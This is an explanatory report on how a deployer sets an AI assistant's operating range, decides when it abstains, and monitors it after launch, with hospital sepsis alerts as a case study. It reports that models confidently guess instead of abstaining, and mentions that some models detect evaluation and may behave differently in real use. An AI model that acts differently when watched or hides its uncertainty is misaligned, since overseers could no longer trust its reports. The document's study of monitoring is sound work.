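| Environment | Company website, with current tariffs loaded | Billing system in normal operation |
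| Excluded uses | Emergencies, legal claims, debt advice | Business accounts, suspected fraud |
| Tools | Read the customer's own account | Read meter data, post credits |
| Spending cap | No power to spend | $50 a bill, $1,000 a day |
| Needs approval | Any promise of a refund | Any larger credit |

The company should enforce the last three rows in the software around the model. A model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, but an agent without a tool for deleting records can't delete any, whatever a customer types. The daily cap also limits the loss if every other safeguard fails.

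NIST asks for most of this under Map. Under Map 3.3, the scope also has to fit the type of system, such as a classifier or a generative model. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook's advice on that function, suggests recording the minimum functionality the system must have, the geographic area and the social norms of the setting. NIST also wants organisations to define and review "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for giving a drug for an unapproved purpose. It wants them to expect that people will reuse, repurpose and sometimes misuse any widely deployed tool, and suggests considering whether the setting is narrow enough for AI.

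Map 2.2 calls for a record of the system's knowledge limits that is good enough to help the people who use the system to make decisions. A line such as "may be inaccurate" would not help them. Measure 2.5 covers the limits of generalisation. To find out how far a system's results carry over to new conditions, most deployers have to ask their supplier or run tests. Measure 2.6 covers failing safely, and NIST expects the safety measurements to include real-time monitoring and response times for failures. NIST does not specify how a system should recognise that it has reached the limits of its knowledge.

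### What carmakers do, and why it is harder with text

Engineers of automated vehicles, who have worked on the same problem for longer, call an operating range the *operational design domain*. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system was designed, including restrictions on weather, place, time of day and type of road. A motorway driving system, for example, might work only by day, in dry weather and on roads with a central barrier.

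According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions that define its domain, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who can't demonstrate this may have to narrow the conditions. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common taxonomy and format for writing the conditions down.

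The British Standards Institution's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) separates the design domain from the *target operational domain*, the real-world conditions where the vehicle will drive, some of which may lie outside the design domain. The utility has the same gap between the questions it tested and what people type into its website. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain*, a 2024 paper, stresses that a design domain belongs to one particular vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. By the same logic, a utility that replaces the model behind its assistant can't assume that the old range still applies.

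Out-of-range cases are harder to detect for a chatbot limited to billing questions than for a car. A car can check for rain with a sensor, for its location with a map and for darkness with a clock. No instrument measures whether a message is a billing question, so another program, often another language model, has to classify it, and that program also makes errors. A message can also be only partly within range, as when a customer asks about a due date and mentions that the meter is sparking.

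A chatbot also appears to have fewer limits than a car. Engineers grade driving automation up to level 5, at which a vehicle can drive anywhere. ISO notes that the design domain is unlimited at that level, and its standard is mainly for levels 3 and 4, where limits exist. A text box that accepts anything looks to the customer like a level 5 system, even if the company only has evidence that it works for questions in English about household bills.

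The utility can gain some of the carmakers' advantage by making conditions measurable. It can require a login, detect the language, and open the assistant only from the page of a particular bill. These checks screen out many unsuitable questions without anyone interpreting them. To catch the others, the assistant needs some sign that a case is doubtful, and its safe state is to hand the case over to staff.

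### Signs of a doubtful case

Confidence scores are the most common sign that a case may fall outside a system's range. A predictive model usually attaches one to each output, such as 0.93 for "will pay late". A language model can output its confidence in words, or an engineer can read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. In another method, P(True), the engineer gives the model its answer in a new chat, prompts it to judge whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score.

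A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often answers with that score are right. Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. They report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts.

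For a handover, it matters most that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If the assistant is right 96% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.96, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores can't help anyone find the wrong answers. If wrong answers do tend to score lower, the company can find a suitable cut-off by experiment, even if the scores are too high.

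Confidence scores can also be high on inputs unlike anything the system has seen, so engineers often add a check for unfamiliarity. They convert each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. If a new question's embedding is far from that of every question in the test set, the system hands the question over. This check catches cases such as a customer pasting in a tenancy agreement. It is less likely to catch a question about a new tariff, which looks much like a question about an old one, and it may hand over easy questions that are worded unusually.

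Repeating the question gives a third kind of evidence, because confabulated answers tend to differ between attempts (*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*). Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%.

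That is a large gain for a little extra computing. At $0.10 an answer, the utility could afford to ask each question twice. But agreement between answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as quoting last year's tariff because an old price list is still in its files. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, against relying only on entropy, a measure of how widely a model's possible answers are spread. A well-designed assistant would combine several signals and check prices directly against the tariff table.

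### How many cases to hand over

Whatever signal the system uses, somebody has to choose the score below which it abstains. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions of two quantities that describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter cut-off usually lowers both.

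Suppose the utility's assistant has to answer all 10,000 questions it receives in a week and gets 400 wrong. That is 4%, twice the limit. The company ranks the questions by confidence and finds that the 1,500 least certain contain 298 of the errors. If staff answer those instead, the assistant answers the other 8,500 and gets 102 wrong, or 1.2%.

| | Coverage | Wrong answers by the assistant | Selective risk |
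|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 400 | 4% |
| Hand over 1,500 at random | 85% | about 340 | 4% |
| Hand over the 1,500 least certain | 85% | 102 | 1.2% |
| Hand over 205 with perfect ranking | 98% | 195 | just under 2% |

Random handover achieves nothing, so the improvement comes entirely from the ranking. The last row shows the best result any ranking could achieve. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that a system with error rate μ and an error limit α below μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, if the method makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed. For the utility, that is 0.02/0.98, or about 2%. The minimum is much higher for weaker systems. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates it for models that pick out names in text under a 10% limit. A model with 72 billion parameters and a 24% error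 rate must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and one with 3 billion parameters and a 42% error rate on at least 35.6%.

Real rankings are imperfect, so the utility hands over far more cases than the minimum. The AI would have answered 1,202 of these 1,500 cases correctly. The handover still saves money under the invented costs from before ($5 for a staff answer, $0.10 for an AI answer and $40 for an error). Letting the AI answer everything costs $17,000 a week, and the handover lowers that to about $14,400 if staff get 3% of the 1,500 wrong. They may do worse, since these questions are probably harder than average.

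### Choosing the cut-off

The company shouldn't choose the cut-off using questions that engineers used to build or tune the assistant, because the assistant will look better on those than on new ones. The company needs a separate *calibration set* of recent questions with answers that staff have marked. For each possible cut-off, it counts the answers and errors that would remain and works out an upper bound on the true error rate, as for a launch test. It then picks the cut-off that lets through the most questions while the bound stays under 2%.

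If staff mark a whole week of answers and find 102 errors in 8,500, the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%, so the cut-off passes easily and the company could try a looser one. But marking all 10,000 would cost $50,000, at $5 each. A sample of 1,000 costs $5,000 but leaves only about 850 answers after the handover, and the company can accept at most 10 errors among them. An assistant with a true selective risk of 1.2% would pass that test only 56% of the time. The company may therefore spend what it saves on marking on extra handovers.

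If the company tests many cut-offs, one may pass by luck, as with repeated launch tests. A standard remedy is to fix the order in advance, start with a strict cut-off, loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure. The first cut-off can't be so strict that it leaves too few answers to test, because even 100 answers without an error only show that the error rate is below 3%. The company should also run the calculation separately for Spanish, because an overall error rate of 1.2% could again hide a high rate in Spanish.

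*Conformal risk control* is a more formal method, which *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes as a way to control the expected value of a loss. Here the loss is 1 if the assistant gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With *n* calibration questions, the company picks the loosest cut-off for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

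The added 1 allows for the next question, which the model might answer wrongly. With 1,000 questions and a 2% limit, the rule permits 19 wrong answers, since 20/1,001 is just under 2%. The rule then guarantees that the next question has at most a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer. This holds for any model, because a poor one has to abstain more often.

Nineteen is almost twice the 10 errors the upper bound allowed, because the guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, it holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so an unlucky set can make the cut-off too loose. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* contrasts this with the learn-then-test approach, which, like the upper bound, controls risk with high probability. Second, the rule as written measures errors as a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. If the assistant answers only 900 of the 1,000 and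 gets 19 wrong, its selective risk is 2.1%, above the company's limit. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats total risk across deployed outputs and risk per deployed output as separate targets, and the company has to decide which one its limit refers to. Selective risk seems the better choice, because customers who get an answer care about the error rate among answers.

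All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data. Strictly, the cases have to be *exchangeable*, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to have come in any order. Calibration cases from December are not exchangeable with January's cases if the tariffs change on New Year's Day. Drift breaks the assumption more slowly, which is one reason to keep monitoring a system after launch.

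An experiment in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) illustrates the danger. Moon set a cut-off on P(True) for small open models using one set of quiz questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so the change was mild compared with what a company might meet. Even so, at a threshold of 75%, the cut-off did worse than simply telling the model it could abstain.

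Some researchers try to do without the assumption. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that keeps updating its rule for abstaining as it receives feedback on its answers. The questions may come from someone who adapts to the system's past behaviour. Strict control is generally impossible in this setting, so the method aims only for the total excess over the limit to grow more slowly than the number of questions. The average excess then shrinks towards zero over a long enough period, but a company could still exceed its limit for weeks.

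The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers were marked. If the markers miss one wrong answer in five, a certified error rate of 2% is really 2.5%, and nobody can calculate the difference from the marks alone.

### Do language models abstain when they should?

A cut-off outside the model would matter less if models reliably declined questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out something essential, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, asking for the missing fact or pointing out the problem.

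Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger versions of the same model were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason before answering did worse than the models they were built from, abstaining 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, where the training had raised their accuracy. Their reasoning often included doubt, but they then made up the missing fact and gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models contain internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect those signs.

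A prompt describing when to abstain helped, without causing many more refusals of questions the models should have answered. The scores are approximate because another language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers 88% of the time. The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also old. Newer studies have found some, but not all, of the same weaknesses.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that can interpret images on 6,069 instructions for a robot, each paired with a picture. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction referred to a missing object, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again led to less abstention, perhaps because the models used it to construct a plausible plan. Ambiguous instructions should worry the utility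 more, because "why is my bill so high?" can easily refer to any of several bills.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models on sources, such as sound and pictures, that contradicted one another. Step-by-step reasoning improved abstention in eight of the ten models, so it doesn't always harm abstention. Its effect may depend on whether the extra steps help the model compare evidence or fill gaps. People abstained on about 98% of the cases where the evidence truly conflicted, compared with 82% for the best model. Models also abstained too often when they had enough evidence.

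Factual recall shows the clearest progress. AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the test appeared, Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate at 39%, but they gave wrong answers to 64% and 81%, respectively, of the questions they didn't get right. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy and ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67.

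Those figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstains, wholly or partly, on about 9%. It answers far more questions correctly than its predecessors, but on the rest it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, the lowest rate of any model. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third lowest at 8%. A buyer who looks only at this rate could end up with an assistant that rarely answers anything, so reports have to give coverage alongside it.

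Neither result shows how a model will behave with a company's own data. An easy test is to ask about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. The utility could ask its assistant about an invented "Moonlight Saver" tariff. An assistant that quotes a price for it will probably also make up details of real tariffs that only a few hundred customers still have.

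### Why scoring may encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential evaluations they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and data, so they select models that guess.

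Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrates the effect. The older o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. A company that chose by accuracy would get almost four times as many wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) re-scored older SimpleQA results with a penalty for errors and found similar reversals. GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, a much less accurate model that attempted only a quarter of the questions.

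As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test penalizes errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 gives 75%. Under such rules, their two-answer check improved the scores of all four leading models they tested, whereas the same check lowered them under ordinary accuracy scoring.

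The incentive is real, but the evidence that it explains how today's models behave is indirect. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against one useful fix, but not that developers have rejected fixes for that reason. The results on AA-Omniscience suggest that at least some developers now train models to hold back when unsure. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, which is a point in favour of ordinary tests.

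A deployer could state the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt. How well that works depends on the model. The four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they were still so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on 14,267 questions, stating a reward for abstaining in the prompt lowered the error rate among answers in every setting. Adding guidance on norms lowered it by a further 1.9 to 6.3 percentage points, while the models kept between 81% and 93% of their correct answers.

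Moon's small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, hardly used the threshold. A prompt line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models made inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. A company that saw only the jump to 91% might think the assistant had become careful, when it had reacted mainly to the wording. The company should change the threshold in its prompt and check that the answers change too.

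Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of training in which two-thirds of the examples were abstentions. These came from questions on which an earlier version of the model had mostly abstained and otherwise been wrong. In a second stage, the developers trained the model by trial and error on questions that it sometimes answered and sometimes abstained on. Confident errors fell as training went on, while accuracy on questions the model was known to be able to answer stayed about the same. A model like this would probably reduce the utility's handovers, but its confidence scores would differ from the old model's, so the utility would have to mark a new sample and choose the cut-off again before switching.

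## How is a system watched in use, and when should an alarm go off?

The utility's launch test and cut-off reflect how its assistant did on questions from a few weeks. NIST asks organisations to monitor systems in production (Measure 2.4) and to have methods, staff and records for tracking risks over time, including unforeseen ones (Measure 3.1). It doesn't specify how often to check or how bad a result must be before somebody acts, so each organisation has to design its own alarm.

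### Why a system can pass its tests and fail later

Some of the best-documented cases of drift come from hospitals. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, trace them to changes in technology, population and behaviour. A routine update to a hospital's records software can redefine a variable that a model depends on, so the model makes wrong predictions from data that look valid. A city hospital that takes over rural practices gets patients unlike those in its model's training data. Models of heart disease became miscalibrated once many patients took statins.

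Something similar could happen to the utility. Its billing software might start to include uncleared payments in the "balance" field, and the assistant would then quote wrong sums even though nobody had changed it. The company might take over the customers of a failed competitor, many of whom have prepayment meters. Customers who find the assistant quick may also ask it harder questions than they did in the test weeks.

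An update from the model's supplier can cause the most abrupt change. Many deployers rent their model over the internet, and the supplier replaces old versions on its own schedule. The new version may be better on average but follow the utility's prompt less closely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at NIST workshops named rapid vendor releases as an obstacle to monitoring. The utility should ask for notice of updates in its contract and keep to one model version where the supplier allows it.

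### Why accuracy is harder to watch than inputs

A computer can count questions by topic, length and language as they arrive, and track the share that the assistant hands over. To measure accuracy, the company needs the right answers, which may come late. A clerk can check a quoted due date the same day, but if a model predicts that a customer will pay late, the company may wait months to find out whether the prediction was right.

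Sometimes an evaluator never learns whether a prediction was right, because someone acted on it. If a company phones a customer flagged as unlikely to pay on time, and the customer then does, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe this problem in hospitals, where clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the predicted harm and so change the outcomes used to judge the model.

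Changes in a system's inputs are an unreliable sign of changes in its accuracy. After a storm, the utility might get three times as many questions about power cuts, all of which the assistant correctly hands to staff. When tariffs change on New Year's Day, many of the assistant's answers will be wrong if nobody has updated its price list, but a chart of inputs will look normal because customers are asking the same questions as before.

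When correct answers are slow to arrive, *TRIAGE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, recommends watching substitutes such as the spread of predicted risks and confidence scores, and periodically retesting the model on new cases. A jump in one of these substitutes is a good reason to review some cases, but it is only weak evidence about accuracy.

### Reading a random sample

The most direct method is for people to check a random sample of answers. Each week, staff at the utility check 400 of the assistant's 8,500 answers, which costs $2,000 at $5 an answer. (These figures are invented, like the others for this company.)

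Complaints can't replace the sample, because a customer who believes a wrong due date has no reason to complain until the late fee arrives. Surveys are little better. One participant in the NIST workshops expected customers to ignore automated pop-ups unless they were unhappy.

A sample becomes more necessary as people do less of the work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that if AI reports normal X-rays alone, hospitals can no longer compare its readings with a radiologist's. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. The utility has the same problem once its staff stop answering billing questions.

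Checkers miss things too, so the company should slip some known wrong answers into the sample to find out what share they catch.

If the rate of dangerous answers were exactly at its limit, a weekly sample of 400 answers would contain one only about every 25 weeks. Staff should therefore read every answer about disconnection or safety. If one question in 100 is about these topics, they would read about 85 answers a week.

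### Setting the alarm

Some weeks will have more errors than others by chance. The American statistician Walter Shewhart devised the *control chart* in the 1920s to separate chance variation in factory production from real faults. The user plots each week's count against the normal average and investigates any count more than three standard deviations away. The assistant's normal error rate is 1.2%, so 400 answers contain 4.8 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.012 × 0.988), or about 2.2. Three standard deviations above the average is 11.3, so the alarm goes off at 12 errors.

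By the binomial formula, this alarm sounds falsely in about 0.4% of weeks, or about once every five years. If the error rate rises to 3%, about 255 wrong answers reach customers each week instead of 102, and the alarm has about a 54% chance of sounding each week. It takes just under two weeks to sound on average, but it has about a 10% chance of staying silent for three weeks, by which time about 765 wrong answers have gone out.

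The alarm goes off at 12 errors, or 3% of the weekly sample of 400, although the company's limit is 2%. An alarm set at 2%, or 8 errors, would go off in one week out of nine even if the assistant were healthy.

| Alarm at | False alarms at a 1.2% error rate | Chance of an alarm each week at 3% | Average wrong answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | One every 9 weeks | 91% | about 280 |
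| 10 errors | One every 41 weeks | 76% | about 335 |
| 12 errors | One every 5 years | 54% | about 470 |
| 15 errors | One every 150 years | 23% | about 1,130 |

An alarm set at 8 errors catches the failure almost a week sooner than one set at 12, but it gives about six false alarms a year. If the assistant breaks down once a year, about six alarms in seven are false, and staff may learn to ignore them. A sensible compromise is to check another few hundred answers straight away at 10 errors and to start the planned response, which the next section covers, at 12.

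The company could also check more answers. If it checked 800 a week and set the alarm at 19 errors, false alarms would be about as rare as before, and the chance of catching a 3% error rate in any given week would rise to about 87%. The extra checks would cost $104,000 a year. They would shorten the average delay by about 0.7 weeks, which would save the company roughly $4,300 per breakdown at $40 per wrong answer. The company would need about 24 breakdowns a year to recover the cost. This again leaves out what wrong answers cost the customers.

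A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, gets more out of the same 400 answers. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. A weekly chart ignores last week's result, while a CUSUM carries it forward in a running total:

new total = old total + this week's errors − 7, or 0 if that is negative.

The 7 subtracted from each week's errors lies between the normal 4.8 and the 8 or more that the company wants to detect, so the CUSUM total stays near zero when errors are normal and climbs when they stay high. Suppose the alarm sounds at a total of 6. Three weeks with 9, 8 and 10 errors give totals of 2, 3 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the third week, although no single week reached 12 errors.

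With these settings, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 300 weeks, slightly less often than the weekly chart. It takes about as long as the weekly chart to detect a jump in the error rate to 3%, but it detects slow declines in performance sooner. If the error rate rises gradually to exactly 2%, the CUSUM takes five and a half weeks on average to detect the change, while the weekly chart takes nine. The company can add the CUSUM with one line in a spreadsheet.

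Neither method reliably detects a problem in a small group. If the company opened the assistant to Spanish speakers, about 20 of the 400 sampled answers would be in Spanish. If the error rate in Spanish then rose tenfold, from 1.2% to 12%, the whole sample would contain 7 errors on average, and an alarm set at 12 would sound only about one week in 20. As with the launch test, the company can check extra Spanish answers separately, but every additional chart adds false alarms. With 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm in 0.4% of weeks, at least one would sound falsely about every 14 weeks.

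### Comparing this month's questions with last month's

To watch the inputs, the company sorts questions into types and compares each type's share with its share in the test set. Lenders have long summarised such comparisons in a *population stability index*. For each type, they multiply the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and add up the results. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the shares have changed little, and one above 0.25 means they have changed a lot.

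The index can stay low even when a change in the mix of questions leads to many more wrong answers. Suppose questions about payments for solar power rise from 2% to 6% of the 10,000 asked each week, while the other topics stay in proportion to one another. The index is about 0.05, well below the first warning level. But if the assistant gets a fifth of the solar questions wrong, the change alone adds 80 wrong answers a week.

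Tests of statistical significance have the opposite fault at this volume, because even a rise in one type from 20% to 21.2% between two weeks would count as significant. It is more useful to list the types that have grown fastest and have staff read some answers from each.

Inputs also vary with the calendar. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a hospital informaticist says that predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. The informaticist's team allows for such patterns when it sets thresholds. The utility should compare the first cold month of winter with the same month a year earlier, if it has the data.

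### Testing again after an update

Before the company switches to a new version of the model, it can run both versions on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Using the same questions for both reduces the role of chance but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the old version gets 12 of 1,000 wrong and the new one 18, with 6 errors in common. The new version has fixed 6 errors and introduced 12. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would still happen about 12% of the time. The totals are therefore only weak evidence that the new version is worse, but staff can read the 12 new errors in an hour and may find that most concern one tariff.

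A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time. Its answers go out of date when prices change, and engineers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes will eventually fit the prompt to those questions. The company should add recent questions regularly and keep some hidden from the engineers. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the company should also run a short version of the set every day.

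Test sets also have a limit that updating can't fix. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. A silent trial on live questions partly addresses this. The new version answers alongside the old one for a week or two, customers see only the old version's answers, and staff mark a sample of answers from both versions.

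### Using a model to mark the answers

A second language model can mark all 8,500 answers for about $850 a week, if marking costs the same $0.10 as answering. Researchers have found that such graders tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own, and that the order of two answers can affect which one they choose. A grader may also make the same mistakes as the assistant, particularly if both rely on the same outdated price list. In AbstentionBench, the grader's marks differed from people's on 12% of answers, which would be too often to reliably measure an error rate of 1.2%.

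A grader can still be useful if the company knows how often it errs. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. In a normal week it flags 92 of the 102 wrong answers and 168 right ones, 260 in all. Taken at face value, that is an error rate of 3.1%, well over the limit. The company can correct for the grader's mistakes:

true error rate = (share flagged − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1.2%.

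If the assistant's error rate rises to 3%, the number of flags rises to about 395. Random variation would rarely move the normal count by more than 50, so the company would almost certainly notice the rise within a week, whereas its 400 human checks give it only a 54% chance of detecting the rise.

The grader can also drift. If it starts to flag 3% of right answers instead of 2%, the formula gives an error rate of 2.3% even though the assistant hasn't changed. People therefore have to keep marking a random sample, including answers that the grader passed. The grader should probably raise the alarm, while people measure the error rate. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted still haven't settled how to combine the two.

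### What happened to hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the sepsis model's alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the extra alerts to drift, since the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and how fever related to bacterial sepsis.

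*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found a similar rise elsewhere. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The study did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. The rise meant more work for nurses, which can justify a pause, but it doesn't establish that the model had become less accurate.

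A second study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found that the model had been weak before the pandemic. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised alerts on 18% of them but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. A random patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a random patient without it (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63), where guessing would give 50%. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case.

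Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, so its model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) supports the lower figure, with a pooled AUC of 0.65 across three studies. A hospital that watched only for a decline from this starting level would have missed the problem, so a hospital has to test the model locally before monitoring it.

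Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so no hospital can safely use another's cut-off.

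False alarms remain a burden, as staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new model's AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses experience the alerts one at a time, so a hospital that monitors only the per-stay figure will underestimate their workload.

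Health care organisations have been slow to adopt the better version. In August 2025, 95 of them, with 731 hospitals, used it, while more than 100 still used the original.

### How much monitoring organisations do

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest account of the practical difficulties. NIST held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, here with invented examples for the utility:

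| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Weekly error count |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who ask again or ring up |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Attempts to see another customer's balance |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Required wording on disconnection |
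| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Change in arrears among poorer customers |

The largest gap across these categories is the lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. Practitioners also lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for acting and reliable sets of correct answers. Some pointed out that monitoring can invade privacy, since somebody has to read customers' conversations. Practitioners did not agree on who should monitor, how often, or what should trigger a new evaluation. The report collects opinions and published work but doesn't test any method, so a company can use it to find what its plan has left out, but not to choose between a control chart and a CUSUM. Its wider categories also depend on knowing how a system affects people, which a later section covers.

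Surveys suggest that most hospitals do some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know. About half of the hospitals responded. A brief yearly check of a dashboard may also count as monitoring.

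Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, and found no example of a structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining AI in healthcare. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that some institutions prefer not to look for problems, because they are not always liable for harm they didn't know about. The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, so it can't show how common these failures are.

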